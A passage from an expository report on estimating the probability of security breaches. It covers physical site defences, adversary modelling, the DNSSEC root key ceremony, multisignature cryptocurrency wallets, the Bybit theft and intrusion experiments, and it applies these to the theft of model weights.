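A site can produce much of this data itself. Staff can try to get past a sensor many times and count the alarms, time trained people getting through a copy of a barrier, and hold unannounced drills to measure how quickly guards respond. Security managers can schedule more trials when they need them, whereas reactor engineers had to wait for rare accidents to test a whole safety system.

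The results cover only the methods the testers tried. A sensor that caught 80 percent of the testers may do worse against a method none of them thought of. Delay times are also less certain than they look. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, writing for Sandia, say the traditional approach adds up the time for each task with little regard for uncertainty or for the loss of efficiency over a long sequence of tasks.

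Neutralisation is harder to test. Sites stage mock battles and run computer simulations, but nobody fires live ammunition, and the guards usually know it is an exercise. The estimate therefore depends heavily on judgement. It also depends on assumptions about the attackers, which are themselves largely a matter of judgement: how many there are, what equipment they bring, how well they know the site and whether an employee helps them. Analysts have mostly assumed very capable attackers. This is cautious, but the attack they describe may be much harder to stop than a typical one.

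Gordon and Wyss (2005) consider system effectiveness well understood for physical security, and they looked for methods that would also cover the computers that now control parts of it. The idea of a race also applies to copying data. As an illustration, copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about four and a half hours. If staff need an hour to notice an alarm and cut the connection, the critical detection point comes about three and a half hours into the transfer. It comes earlier if the thief needs only part of the file or has a faster link.

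### An attacker who studies the defences

These calculations rate one path at a time. Attackers can watch the site, talk to former employees and choose the path that suits them best. An analyst could get a single figure for the site by asking experts how likely attackers are to use each path and taking a weighted average, but this would treat the attackers' choice like the random failure of a pump.

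Suppose a site has three paths, on which the attackers succeed with probability 0.05, 0.22 and 0.40. Experts expect them to use path A in 60 percent of campaigns, B in 30 percent and C in 10 percent. The weighted average is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14.

Attackers who know the site take path C and succeed with probability 0.40, almost three times the average. If the site can lower the attackers' chance of success to 0.10 on only one of paths B and C, the two ways of combining the paths also lead to different choices about which to fix.

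| Design | Path A | Path B | Path C | Weighted average | Weakest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| B strengthened | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C strengthened | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A site that went by the average would strengthen B, which would make no difference to well-informed attackers. Strengthening C would nearly halve their chance of success, but would not bring it down to 0.10, because they would switch to B.

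In *Analysis of Alternatives for Risk Assessment Methodologies and Tools*, Nachtigal, Fruetel and colleagues (2013) use "adaptive risk" for threats that people cause intentionally and "non-adaptive risk" for natural and technological hazards. They also point out that attackers who are not committed to a particular target may look elsewhere when a site's basic precautions block the easy options. That reduces the risk for that site and may increase it for its neighbours.

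### The National Research Council's reviews

The objection became a public dispute over bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree with 17 steps, from the terrorists' decision to attack to the release of the agent and its effects. Experts supplied probabilities for the steps, including the terrorists' choices of target and agent. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method.

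In the council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), the committee encouraged the department to build on its work, though it warned that event trees were not designed to model intelligent adversaries. The committee had heard only briefings by then. After reading the full documentation, it also found mathematical errors, and in 2008 it advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment before correcting them.

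The National Research Council called it inappropriate to rely exclusively on experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions. It said the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee recommended using other models in addition to event trees, and it still wanted expert opinion on facts such as the terrorists' resources.

Some of its other criticisms also apply to estimates of weight theft. The department had asked experts for a probability distribution over each probability, but the committee showed that the averages alone gave the same result. (An expert who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 can say 0.2.) The department had also published only relative risks without saying what it had divided them by, so readers could not tell whether the top-ranked risk was large or small. And it had modelled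 repeated attacks with unchanged probabilities, although the first attack would change everybody's behaviour. The formula for ten independent campaigns against a store of weights has the same weakness if later attackers or the defenders learn from earlier attempts.

Five committee members made the case more bluntly in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the department's method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to it using planes. Multiplying the two would have given a tiny number, so the risk would have looked insignificant.

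This example proves less than it seems to. If there are 100 possible targets and 10 possible weapons, and the experts have no idea which the terrorists prefer, they will assign each combination a probability of 1 in 1,000 even if an attack is certain. The event tree adds up all the combinations, so the total can still be right. But the small probability of one combination is not a reason to leave it undefended, because it reflects the experts' ignorance of a choice the terrorists may already have made.

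Congress then had the National Nuclear Security Administration, which guards American nuclear weapons and weapons material, seek advice on whether probabilistic risk assessment could improve its security. This was closer to Sandia's original subject. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using the method to design that security "at this time". The committee saw no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies a creative adversary might use, or their probabilities of success. This goes further than the objection of 2008, because it also casts doubt on estimates of an attack's chance of succeeding once it has begun.

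The committee still recommended some of the method's tools, especially for studying how security measures depend on each other, an area it counted among the agency's main shortcomings. The radio link shared by all the sensors in the example above is one such dependence.

The council published its recommendations but withheld the underlying findings as too sensitive, so outsiders can't check how poorly the numbers had worked at real sites. The review covered cyber security only where it affected the physical protection of weapons and material, and it left out the protection of classified documents. Its conclusions therefore apply to the theft of model weights only by analogy.

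### The defence of probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities and event trees. They write the risk of an attack as

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) the probability that it succeeds and C the damage. They accept that P(A) is the hardest of these to estimate. Experts struggle to give an absolute probability of an attack in the next ten years, but they find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely, for example by comparing the technical difficulties.

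Ezell and colleagues answered critics who considered intelligence too uncertain for numbers by arguing that governments act on it anyway and that words make it vaguer. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Numbers would have exposed the disagreement before the document went out, though they would not have shown who was right.

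Ezell and colleagues dealt differently with the problem of attackers who adapt. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so experts can estimate the chance of an attack given today's defences and estimate it again when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between an attack and a natural hazard in this respect. They also pointed out that it is hard to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans because of it, so they suggested showing decision makers the old and new estimates side by side.

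This works for judging a single design but becomes impractical for choosing among many. A site with ten optional upgrades has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible designs, and because the attackers' preferences could differ for each, experts would have to answer the same questions 1,024 times. The argument also doesn't account for attackers who know things that the experts don't. An expert may be right to say, given the available information, that a door is probably locked, even though an insider has told the attackers that it isn't.

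Much of the dispute was about P(A), the probability of an attack. Analysts who state their results per campaign can leave that estimate to intelligence agencies. They still have to account for the attackers' choice of path, because it also affects P(S|A), the probability that an attack succeeds.

### Three ways to deal with the attackers' choice

One answer is to specify the attackers in advance. A design-basis threat describes the attackers that a site must be able to withstand, including their number, weapons, equipment, knowledge and help from insiders. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Energy was using this approach to protect nuclear weapons material when the 2011 review began. The approach replaces the question of how likely a theft is with the question of how well the site would do against these attackers, which tests and exercises can help to answer. RAND's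 operational capacities play a similar role for model weights.

A site designed to beat five attackers may do badly against eight, and its rating won't reflect this. Officials who decide how many attackers a site must be able to beat also have to consider the cost of more guards, so the threat on paper may be weaker than the real one. The National Research Council recommended considering a range of attacker capabilities, strategies and tactics. An analyst can do that by reporting effectiveness against several kinds of attacking groups, for example 0.9 against five people and 0.3 against eight.

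Even for fixed attackers, the analyst has to combine the paths. The cautious way is to report the weakest one, as in the last column of the table above. Sandia National Laboratories' training software, *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, takes this approach by searching the adversary sequence diagram for the paths with the lowest probability of interruption.

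The weakest path gives too high a figure for attackers who don't know the site. If they picked one of the three paths at random, they would succeed with probability 0.22, compared with 0.40 for those who know that C is weakest. The figure can also be too low. Suppose each of three doors has a 10 percent chance of being unlocked on a given night, independently of the others, and an unlocked door means a successful theft. The analyst rates every path at 0.10, so the weakest path is also at 0.10. Attackers who can find out which doors are unlocked succeed whenever at least one of them is, with probability

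1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

A maximum over paths is therefore a safe upper limit only if the attackers know no more about the paths than the analyst does.

A game model goes further and calculates the choices of both sides. Suppose the site with the three paths, where attackers succeed with probabilities of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.40, also has one mobile team of guards that can wait near B or C each night. The team lowers the attackers' chance from 0.22 to 0.02 on B, or from 0.40 to 0.04 on C. If it always waits at C, the attackers use B and succeed with probability 0.22. If it chooses at random and spends 68 percent of its nights at C, the attackers' chance is about 0.16 on either path, even if they know that percentage. Any other split would give them a better chance on one of the two paths.

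The game also calculates how often the attackers should choose each path, which is what the council meant by making the adversary's choice an output. The attackers' best strategy is to use B in 64 percent of campaigns, because the guards are at C more often. Experts who looked only at the doors might well have expected C, which is the weaker path when unguarded.

The 2008 committee proposed three models of this general kind. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* (2008), an appendix to its report, describes one with three moves. The defender invests in countermeasures, the attacker observes them and attacks as effectively as possible, and the defender then makes the best use of what those investments provided. Solving the model also identifies the most damaging attacks, so intelligence agencies know which preparations to look for.

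Game-theoretic models need assumptions about what the attackers want and know. Standard game theory assumes that both sides share much of this knowledge, which is doubtful for a secret service and its target. Some analysts prefer adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory and risk analysis and, according to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, does not assume common knowledge. The defender must then supply probabilities for the attackers' aims and beliefs, so the analysis again relies on expert judgement, but at an earlier step.

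A model may assume that attackers want exactly what the defender most wants to prevent. If they want something else, the defender does better than the model predicts, as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* points out. This applies only to attacks included in the model. To find others, the National Research Council told nuclear sites in 2011 to add creative exercises in inventing attack scenarios to their usual assessments, and to keep track of what an adversary could learn about the sites.

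## Signing keys and cryptocurrency: secrets guarded by several people

A cryptographic key is a short string of digits that a thief can copy in an instant, unlike plutonium, which has to be carried past guards. Because this leaves so little time to interrupt a theft, owners of valuable keys often divide control among several people so that none of them can use the key alone. The operator of one such key, which protects the internet's domain name system, has published a probability that the key's guardians will conspire. Sources on cryptocurrency keys include a mathematical model of shared control and a long public record of thefts.

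### Seven people and a safe room

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists the servers for endings such as .com and .org. Since 2010, digital signatures have let software check that nobody has altered this data. The chain of signatures starts with one private key, the root key-signing key. Every few months, the key's operator uses it to sign the working keys of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Someone with a copy of the private key could sign false data that software would accept as genuine.

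Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the root zone's key-signing key (KSK) in the DNSSEC signature system. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. Its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes how it protects the key. PTI stores the key in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without revealing the key. It keeps the modules in safes at more than one site, films everyone who enters, and requires two-factor authentication at each tier of physical security.

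Using the key takes at least seven people in four roles. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the modules and to the material that activates them. That material is kept in safe-deposit boxes, and three of seven crypto officers must bring their physical keys to open them. The administrator holds a second key that every box needs, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). PTI does this work under the name IANA.

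The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management* (Lamb, 2010), a presentation to network operators, describes the original plan for seven officers at each of two American sites. Seven more people would hold shares of a recovery key, for restoring the signing key from an encrypted backup.

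### The one-in-a-million claim

PTI states that it designed these combinations of people so that, if 5 percent of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group of conspirators is below one in a million. A May 2010 draft of *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010), from around the time the root zone was first signed, makes the claim in almost the same words. Neither version includes the calculation, but both describe the result as a binomial probability, which is enough to reconstruct the calculation.

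If each of n people is dishonest with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them are dishonest is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. For the officers, n is 7, k is 3 and p is 0.05. The chance that none is dishonest is 0.698, that exactly one is 0.257 and that exactly two are 0.041. This leaves 0.004 for three or more, or about one in 270. The officers alone therefore come nowhere near one in a million, and the other roles have to supply the rest.

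The 2010 draft gives the number of people in each role, so the whole calculation is possible. The table shows the chance that each role contains enough dishonest people.

| Role | People needed | If 5% are dishonest | If 10% are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrators | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Internal witnesses | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Safe controllers, first pair | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
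| Safe controllers, second pair | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| All roles together | 7 of 19 | 0.0000012 | 0.00011 |

At 5 percent the product is 1.2 in a million, slightly above the published limit. The draft also allowed a second route, in which five of the seven people holding shares of the recovery key and one administrator could restore the key from the backup. That adds 1.1 in a million. A second site with its own seven officers roughly doubles the first figure, bringing the total to about 3.5 in a million. The designers may have counted differently, and an error of this size is small compared with the uncertainty in their assumptions.

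PTI has since tightened the backup route by also requiring a witness and a safe controller. With the staff numbers of 2010, this would lower the chance to about 1 in 50 million. But the 2025 statement gives only the number of administrators and witnesses needed, not the number who hold each role. If ten people held each role, for example, the chance for the main route would be nearly 6 in a million, because conspirators would have more people to recruit from.

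### Where the 5 percent comes from

PTI gives no source for the 5 percent dishonesty rate, and the result depends heavily on it. Because a conspiracy needs seven people, doubling the rate to 10 percent makes a conspiracy about 90 times as likely, raising the chance to roughly 1 in 9,000. At 20 percent, the chance is 1 in 150.

The main evidence about these people's honesty comes from background checks. PTI checks previous jobs, references, education and, where the law allows, credit records, going back at least three years, and repeats the checks at least every five years. The checks may reveal fraud or serious debts, but they can't measure how many people would give in to a large bribe or a threat to their family. The 5 percent figure may well be too high for people acting on their own initiative. The calculation also assumes that dishonest colleagues have already found each other and agreed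 on a plan. The figure could be far too low if a secret service picks its targets and has years to work on them. PTI names neither an adversary nor a period, so readers can't tell which case it had in mind.

Independence is just as doubtful. Suppose the background check is equally likely to be excellent or poor. If it is excellent, nobody who passes is dishonest, and if it is poor, 10 percent of those who pass are. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of a conspiracy is now half of 110 in a million, or 55 in a million. That is 45 times the result under independence. The increase arises because everyone passed the same check, even though nobody in the example influences anybody else.

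PTI does reduce such links. Nobody may hold more than one trusted role, and the outside officers don't share an employer with the administrators. These rules make a conspiracy harder, but no one has published data on how much harder.

In an emergency, the staff can act without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows them to drill open a deposit box, on film, if a signature is about to expire and the physical keys are unavailable. Conspirators who did the same would need only an administrator, a witness and two safe controllers. If each staff member has a 5 percent chance of being willing to collude, the chance of finding those four is about 1 in 3,000.

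The officers can't prevent this kind of theft, but they can detect it afterwards because drilling leaves traces. One participant in the 23rd ceremony, writing for the Internet Society, reported that he had checked the safe and the tamper-evident bags and found no signs of compromise. Detection helps because the operator can replace a stolen signing key, whereas a developer that discovers a theft of model weights has no such remedy. Ljunggren and colleagues describe a procedure for publishing an interim replacement key within 48 hours, and *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) tells network operators how to prepare for a planned change of key, the second since 2010.

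The calculation covers only dishonesty among the trusted people, not flaws in the hardware modules or attackers who deceive honest staff. Popular accounts have stretched the claim beyond this. The Internet Society post quotes Ólafur Guðmundsson, an engineering manager at Cloudflare and a crypto officer, who described the result as the chance that conspirators "could compromise the root-signing key". Readers could easily take that for the total risk to the key.

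### Eyal's wallet model

With seven officers, PTI can hold a ceremony even if four are ill or have lost their keys. But the spare officers make a conspiracy easier. If PTI had only three officers and needed all of them, the chance that all three were dishonest would be 0.0001 at the 5 percent rate, about a thirtieth of the chance that at least three of seven were.

Owners of cryptocurrency face the same trade-off, and their mistakes are harder to undo. The owner's private key authorises transfers on a blockchain, a shared public record of who owns what. *Phoenix* (2021), a paper on designing safer stores for such funds, notes that no authority can reverse a transfer once it is in the record. An owner who loses the key can no longer move the funds.

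Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, built a model that counts both kinds of failure. He uses "wallet" for the rule that determines which combinations of keys can move the money. Each key is in one of four states:

| State of the key | Owner can use it | Thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | yes | no |
| Lost | no | no |
| Leaked | yes | yes |
| Stolen | no | yes |

A wallet works if the owner has enough keys to move the money and the thief doesn't. If both have enough, Eyal counts the wallet as a failure, because each would try to move the money first. The security technologist Bruce Schneier notes in his post *A Taxonomy of Access Control* that the four states apply equally to online accounts.

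To calculate a wallet's failure probability, Eyal lists every combination of states, multiplies the probabilities of the individual keys, and adds up the combinations in which the wallet fails. Take keys that are each lost with probability 0.05, leaked with probability 0.05 and otherwise safe. If the wallet requires both of two keys, it works when both are safe, or when one is safe and the other has leaked:

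0.9² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.90.

It therefore fails 10 percent of the time, as often as a wallet with a single key. The table gives results for other wallets, calculated the same way.

| Keys required | Owner can't move the money | Thief can move the money | Wallet fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.25% | 10% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 10% |
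| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 1.45% |
| Any three of four | 1.40% | 0.05% | 1.45% |
| All of three | 14.3% | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring a second key makes theft twenty times less likely but almost doubles the chance that the owner is locked out. Adding a third key and requiring any two of the three helps with both problems, because the owner can lose one key and still have access, while a thief must steal two. Eyal found that this common rule is the best one for a three-key wallet across a wide range of realistic probabilities.

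The two rows at 1.45 percent show why the total can mislead. Eyal counts a lockout and a theft as equally bad, which makes sense for money that the owner loses either way. A developer encrypting model weights might consider theft worse, because the developer could lose a training run in a lockout, but in a theft somebody else would get the model permanently. That developer would prefer any three of four, where a theft is about fifteen times less likely than with any two of three.

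Stolen keys do the most damage, because the thief gains what the owner loses. If theft is the only danger and every key has the same risk, adding a fourth key to a set of three doesn't help. With three keys, any two of which suffice, the wallet survives the theft of one. With four, it still can't survive the theft of two, because the owner and the thief would then hold two each. With five, it can. If each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, the probability of failure falls from 0.73 percent with three keys to 0.12 percent with five.

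Eyal also found that mixing different types of key often helps. Suppose one of the three keys in the example can't be lost but leaks with probability 0.1, perhaps because the owner has made many backups. The best wallet then requires that key and either of the others, and it fails 1.22 percent of the time instead of 1.45. Even poor keys can be useful. In *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023), which uses a similar model, adding two keys that each leak with probability 0.3 made the system about ten times less likely to fail.

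These gains depend on the keys failing independently, which Eyal assumed for simplicity. He left dependent failures to future work, such as when an owner keeps two keys in the same place or two employees defect together. He also assumed that owners know the probabilities for their keys, while noting that studies to measure them are "critically missing". *Asynchronous Authentication* likewise reports no public statistics on how often credentials fail. The closest figure is a 2019 estimate, cited in *Phoenix*, that 20 percent of all bitcoin mined by then had been lost. But that is a share of coins over the currency's whole history, including early years when coins were worth little and owners had less reason to look after them, so it doesn't give the yearly chance that a careful company loses a key.

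### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a cold wallet, meaning that Bybit kept the keys offline, and every transfer needed several approvals. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the number of approvals at three or more and counts 401,347 ether among the losses.

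Bybit used a service called Safe{Wallet} to prepare transfers and collect approvals. Five days after the theft, The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that Sygnia, the firm investigating for Bybit, had traced the theft to the computer of one developer at Safe. On the day of the theft, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, had described several signers' devices as apparently compromised, suggesting that the attackers had beaten the signers one by one. Sygnia attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group. Sygnia's report, quoted by DL News, had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure, and the security firm Verichains independently reached the same conclusion.

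According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers deceived the developer earlier that month and used his access to enter Safe's cloud account. They then changed the interface that Safe's customers saw. Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, but their approvals gave the attackers control of the wallet.

This wallet would have counted as a success in Eyal's model, because none of its keys was lost, leaked or stolen. The owners kept their keys but used them on the thieves' behalf. Adding correlations between the four states wouldn't have helped, because every key stayed in the safe state. An analyst would have had to ask whether attackers could obtain a signature, which is easier than obtaining a key.

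Having asked that, the analyst could still have gone wrong by treating the signers as independent. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a campaign has a 0.01 chance of deceiving any one signer. If three signers must approve and the attackers have to deceive each of them separately, the theft succeeds with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that the attackers have a 0.002 chance of taking over the interface that all three use, and that each signer then has a 10 percent chance of noticing something wrong. The probability becomes

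0.002 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0015,

about 1,500 times as high. This is a common-cause failure of the kind that the beta factor describes.

A fourth signer with the same interface would reduce the probability only to 0.0013. If instead one of the three signers checked each transfer with separate software and missed only one fraud in a hundred, the probability would fall to 0.002 × 0.9² × 0.01, or about 0.000016. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* similarly concludes that neither several signers nor offline keys guarantee security if attackers can control what the signers see.

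Researchers had described this weakness years before. *2FE* (2020), a paper on encrypting stored data, explains that owners of hardware wallets are supposed to check each payment on the device's screen in case malware has infected their computer. It adds that the devices' very limited displays probably make such attacks more likely to succeed. An analyst in 2024 could therefore have known about the problem, but a fault tree that stopped at the boundary of Bybit's systems would have left out the computer where the attack began.

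### What the record of thefts can calibrate

Cryptocurrency thefts are much easier to count than thefts of secrets, because the transfers appear on a public blockchain and the owner can see that the money is gone.

The usual statistics are still hard to turn into probabilities. *2FE* reports that thieves broke into more than ten major exchanges in 2019 and took hundreds of millions of dollars. The Bybit theft alone was larger. A yearly total in dollars is a poor measure of how many wallets failed. With losses this uneven, it may depend mainly on whether one enormous theft happened that year, and it also moves with the price of the coins.

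Shares of the total have the same defect. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) attributes 43.8 percent of stolen funds to compromised private keys. In a year with twenty key thefts of $50 million each and one theft of $1.4 billion through a false interface, compromised keys would account for 42 percent of the money but 95 percent of the thefts. Classification also affects the figure. Counting Bybit as a key theft, because the thieves got past a wallet protected by keys, would attribute a large sum to compromised keys, a cause that the investigators didn't find.

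To calculate a probability, an analyst also needs to know how many wallets there were. Ten thefts in a year would be a yearly rate of 10 percent per exchange if there were 100 exchanges, and 2 percent if there were 500. Even a correct rate combines the probability of an attempt with the probability that it succeeds. Blockchain data alone can't separate the two, because failed campaigns move no money and leave no record on the blockchain.

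Investigators could compile one useful statistic from thefts alone. For each theft from a wallet that required several approvals, they could record whether the thieves defeated the signers separately or through something the signers shared. If 15 of 20 such thefts had a shared cause, a model that attributed nearly all the risk to separate failures would be wrong. The records would have to come from finished investigations, since the first account of the Bybit theft wrongly suggested that several devices had been compromised.

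The thefts could also supply seed questions for scoring experts. An analyst could ask security specialists how many exchanges from a fixed list will lose more than $10 million to theft in the next twelve months, then check their answers. Some of the thieves work for a state, so these questions would cover attackers as capable as some who might want model weights. But stolen cryptocurrency moves on a public ledger, while a spy who steals weights gains from keeping the theft secret, so skill at predicting exchange thefts may not carry over to predicting weight theft.

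## Company networks: how well security experts estimate attack success

Attackers break into company computers far more often than they empty cryptocurrency exchanges, so company networks offer the best chance to compare estimates of attack success with outcomes. Around 1990, buyers of secure computers relied on ratings such as those in the Orange Book, a 1985 US Department of Defense standard. A high rating meant that a system had many built-in safeguards. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) pointed out in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that these ratings did not measure how well a system would resist an attack. They wanted a measure like the mean time to failure that engineers give for a pump.

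### Effort in place of time

Time alone can't measure how well a system resists deliberate attacks, because even a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the effort that an attacker spends, including money, working hours and skill. Effort also covers attacks in which time hardly matters. A bribe takes a moment to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size. An attacker who hides a flaw in a system during development spends nearly all the effort before the system is in use.

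If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. A control's reliability per campaign is one point on this curve, at the effort that the adversary is willing to spend. To get a yearly probability of theft, the owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues kept that question separate, because the answer depends on the attackers and not on the system.

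The simplest curve is the exponential. If a breach takes 20 hours of work on average (an invented number), the probability that the system withstands e hours of work is R(e) = exp(−e/20), which is 0.61 for 10 hours and 0.14 for 40 hours. Under this curve, an attacker who has already failed for 30 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why real attacks might depart from this in either direction. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as they use them up. But they also learn from failure. Someone who guesses a password from a finite list without repeating a guess gets closer with every wrong one, and could sell the list of wrong guesses to another attacker. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but only data could show whether they do. Some systems might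 also withstand unlimited effort, in which case the curve never falls to zero.

The exponential has an odd consequence when there are several attackers. If they work independently, only their total effort matters, so a hundred people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one who spends a hundred hours. With an average of 200 hours per breach, either case leads to a breach with probability

1 − exp(−100/200) ≈ 0.39.

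Now suppose that every attacker needs 40 hours to learn the system before having any chance of success. The hundred casual attackers then all fail, while the persistent one has 60 hours left to attack and succeeds with probability 0.26. A company that had seen only casual attackers, however many, would have no evidence about the persistent one.

### Students as attackers

Littlewood and colleagues suggested having "tame" attackers attack a real system and recording their effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment that several of the same researchers then ran at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a file server that other people kept using as normal. The attackers were final-year engineering students with ordinary user accounts and a strong interest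 in computers. Twenty-two people came to the briefing, and 13 reported at least one attack or breach. Over seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

These counts can't give a breach rate, because some students reported as one breach what others reported as two. Effort was even harder to measure. Students worked on several attacks at once and couldn't say how many hours each attack had taken, and some left out the time they had spent planning. A program that ran overnight on many machines took its owner a few minutes of work but used a great deal of computing time. Olovsson and colleagues found no clear way to combine such different resources into one number. Some of the most successful attackers also stopped taking part after they gained full control of the server, which they found disappointingly easy.

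The person who ran the network noticed almost none of this. He changed back a password that a student had altered and shut the system down a few times when it was overloaded. An estimate based on his records would have missed most of the breaches, even though the attackers were students who made little effort to hide.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from later experiments. *Developing an empirical study of how qualified subjects might be selected* (Guard, Crossland and colleagues, 2004) reports that 24 students took part, working in 12 pairs. This time the researchers measured effort only by working time, adding up the hours that the partners in each pair had spent preparing and attacking, alone and together.

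Jonsson and Olovsson divided the attack process into three phases. Attackers learn enough to begin in the learning phase, use known methods in the standard phase, and have to think of new ones in the innovative phase. During the standard phase, the working time between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. If that held generally, security engineers could borrow many tools from reliability engineering, which often assume constant failure rates.

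Twelve pairs are too few to establish this. Even if the waiting times follow an exponential distribution exactly, 12 of them with an average of 20 hours give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 39 hours for the true average. The shape of the distribution is harder to estimate than its average. Jonsson and Olovsson tested for a change in the breach rate as the students went on and found no evidence of one, but they acknowledged that the effect might have been too small to show up in their data. Guard and colleagues planned a larger study in which students would work alone for 40 hours each, half of them after two days of training in penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses).

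Jonsson and Olovsson avoided professionals because they wanted to know how well a system withstands its normal users, and they expected experts to reveal only where this particular system needed repair. That choice was sensible for their purpose, but it limits how far the result applies to spies. A state intelligence service can do its learning on its own copy of the target's software, and may arrive with methods that nobody else knows. The exponential result covers neither the learning phase nor attacks that use unknown methods.

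*The Tularosa Study* (2019), a later experiment by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, did recruit professionals. More than 130 red teamers, people whose job is to attack their clients' systems, tried to penetrate a network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and other deceptive defences, and whether participants knew about the deception. They also tested participants' reasoning and memory and measured their heart rates. They believed it was the largest study of its kind on professional red teamers. A similar design could estimate success rates for skilled attackers with little time, though two days is very short compared with a state's campaign.

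### From fault trees to attack trees

A company network has too many parts for anyone to test every combination of attacks, so analysts break the problem down, as they do with reactors. An attack tree is structured like a fault tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and AND and OR gates below. Its lowest events, usually called leaves, are the attacker's actions, whereas those in a fault tree are mostly things that go wrong by themselves. Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999, and many analysts use them without numbers, to list the ways an attacker could get in.

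*Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) sets out a method for adding probabilities to an attack tree. Bryant works on the security of American weapon systems, and his example is an imaginary drone that an adversary wants to take over. He leaves it to intelligence experts to judge whether the adversary will decide to attack. The tree gives only the probability that an attack succeeds once the adversary has chosen it, which corresponds to a campaign's probability of success.

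An attack tree uses the same arithmetic as a fault tree. For example, to send the drone a false navigation message from within, the attacker must control one of its devices (probability 0.01) and then get the message accepted (0.45), which gives a combined probability of 0.0045. But the leaf probabilities depend on who is attacking, so the same tree needs a new set of numbers for every class of adversary. At an OR gate, the usual formula assumes the attacker tries every branch and the branches succeed or fail independently. An attacker who can make only one attempt will do worse than the formula predicts.

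Bryant estimates the leaf probabilities from records where he can. One of his sources lists 83 confirmed cases between 1985 and 2017 in which people working for the US Department of Defense took information out. The department has two to three million staff, so he puts the chance that a given person is such an insider at about one in a million. As a worst case, he assumes that nine out of ten are never caught, which raises the chance to one in 100,000. For a drone with 200 operators, the leaf probability is then 0.002.

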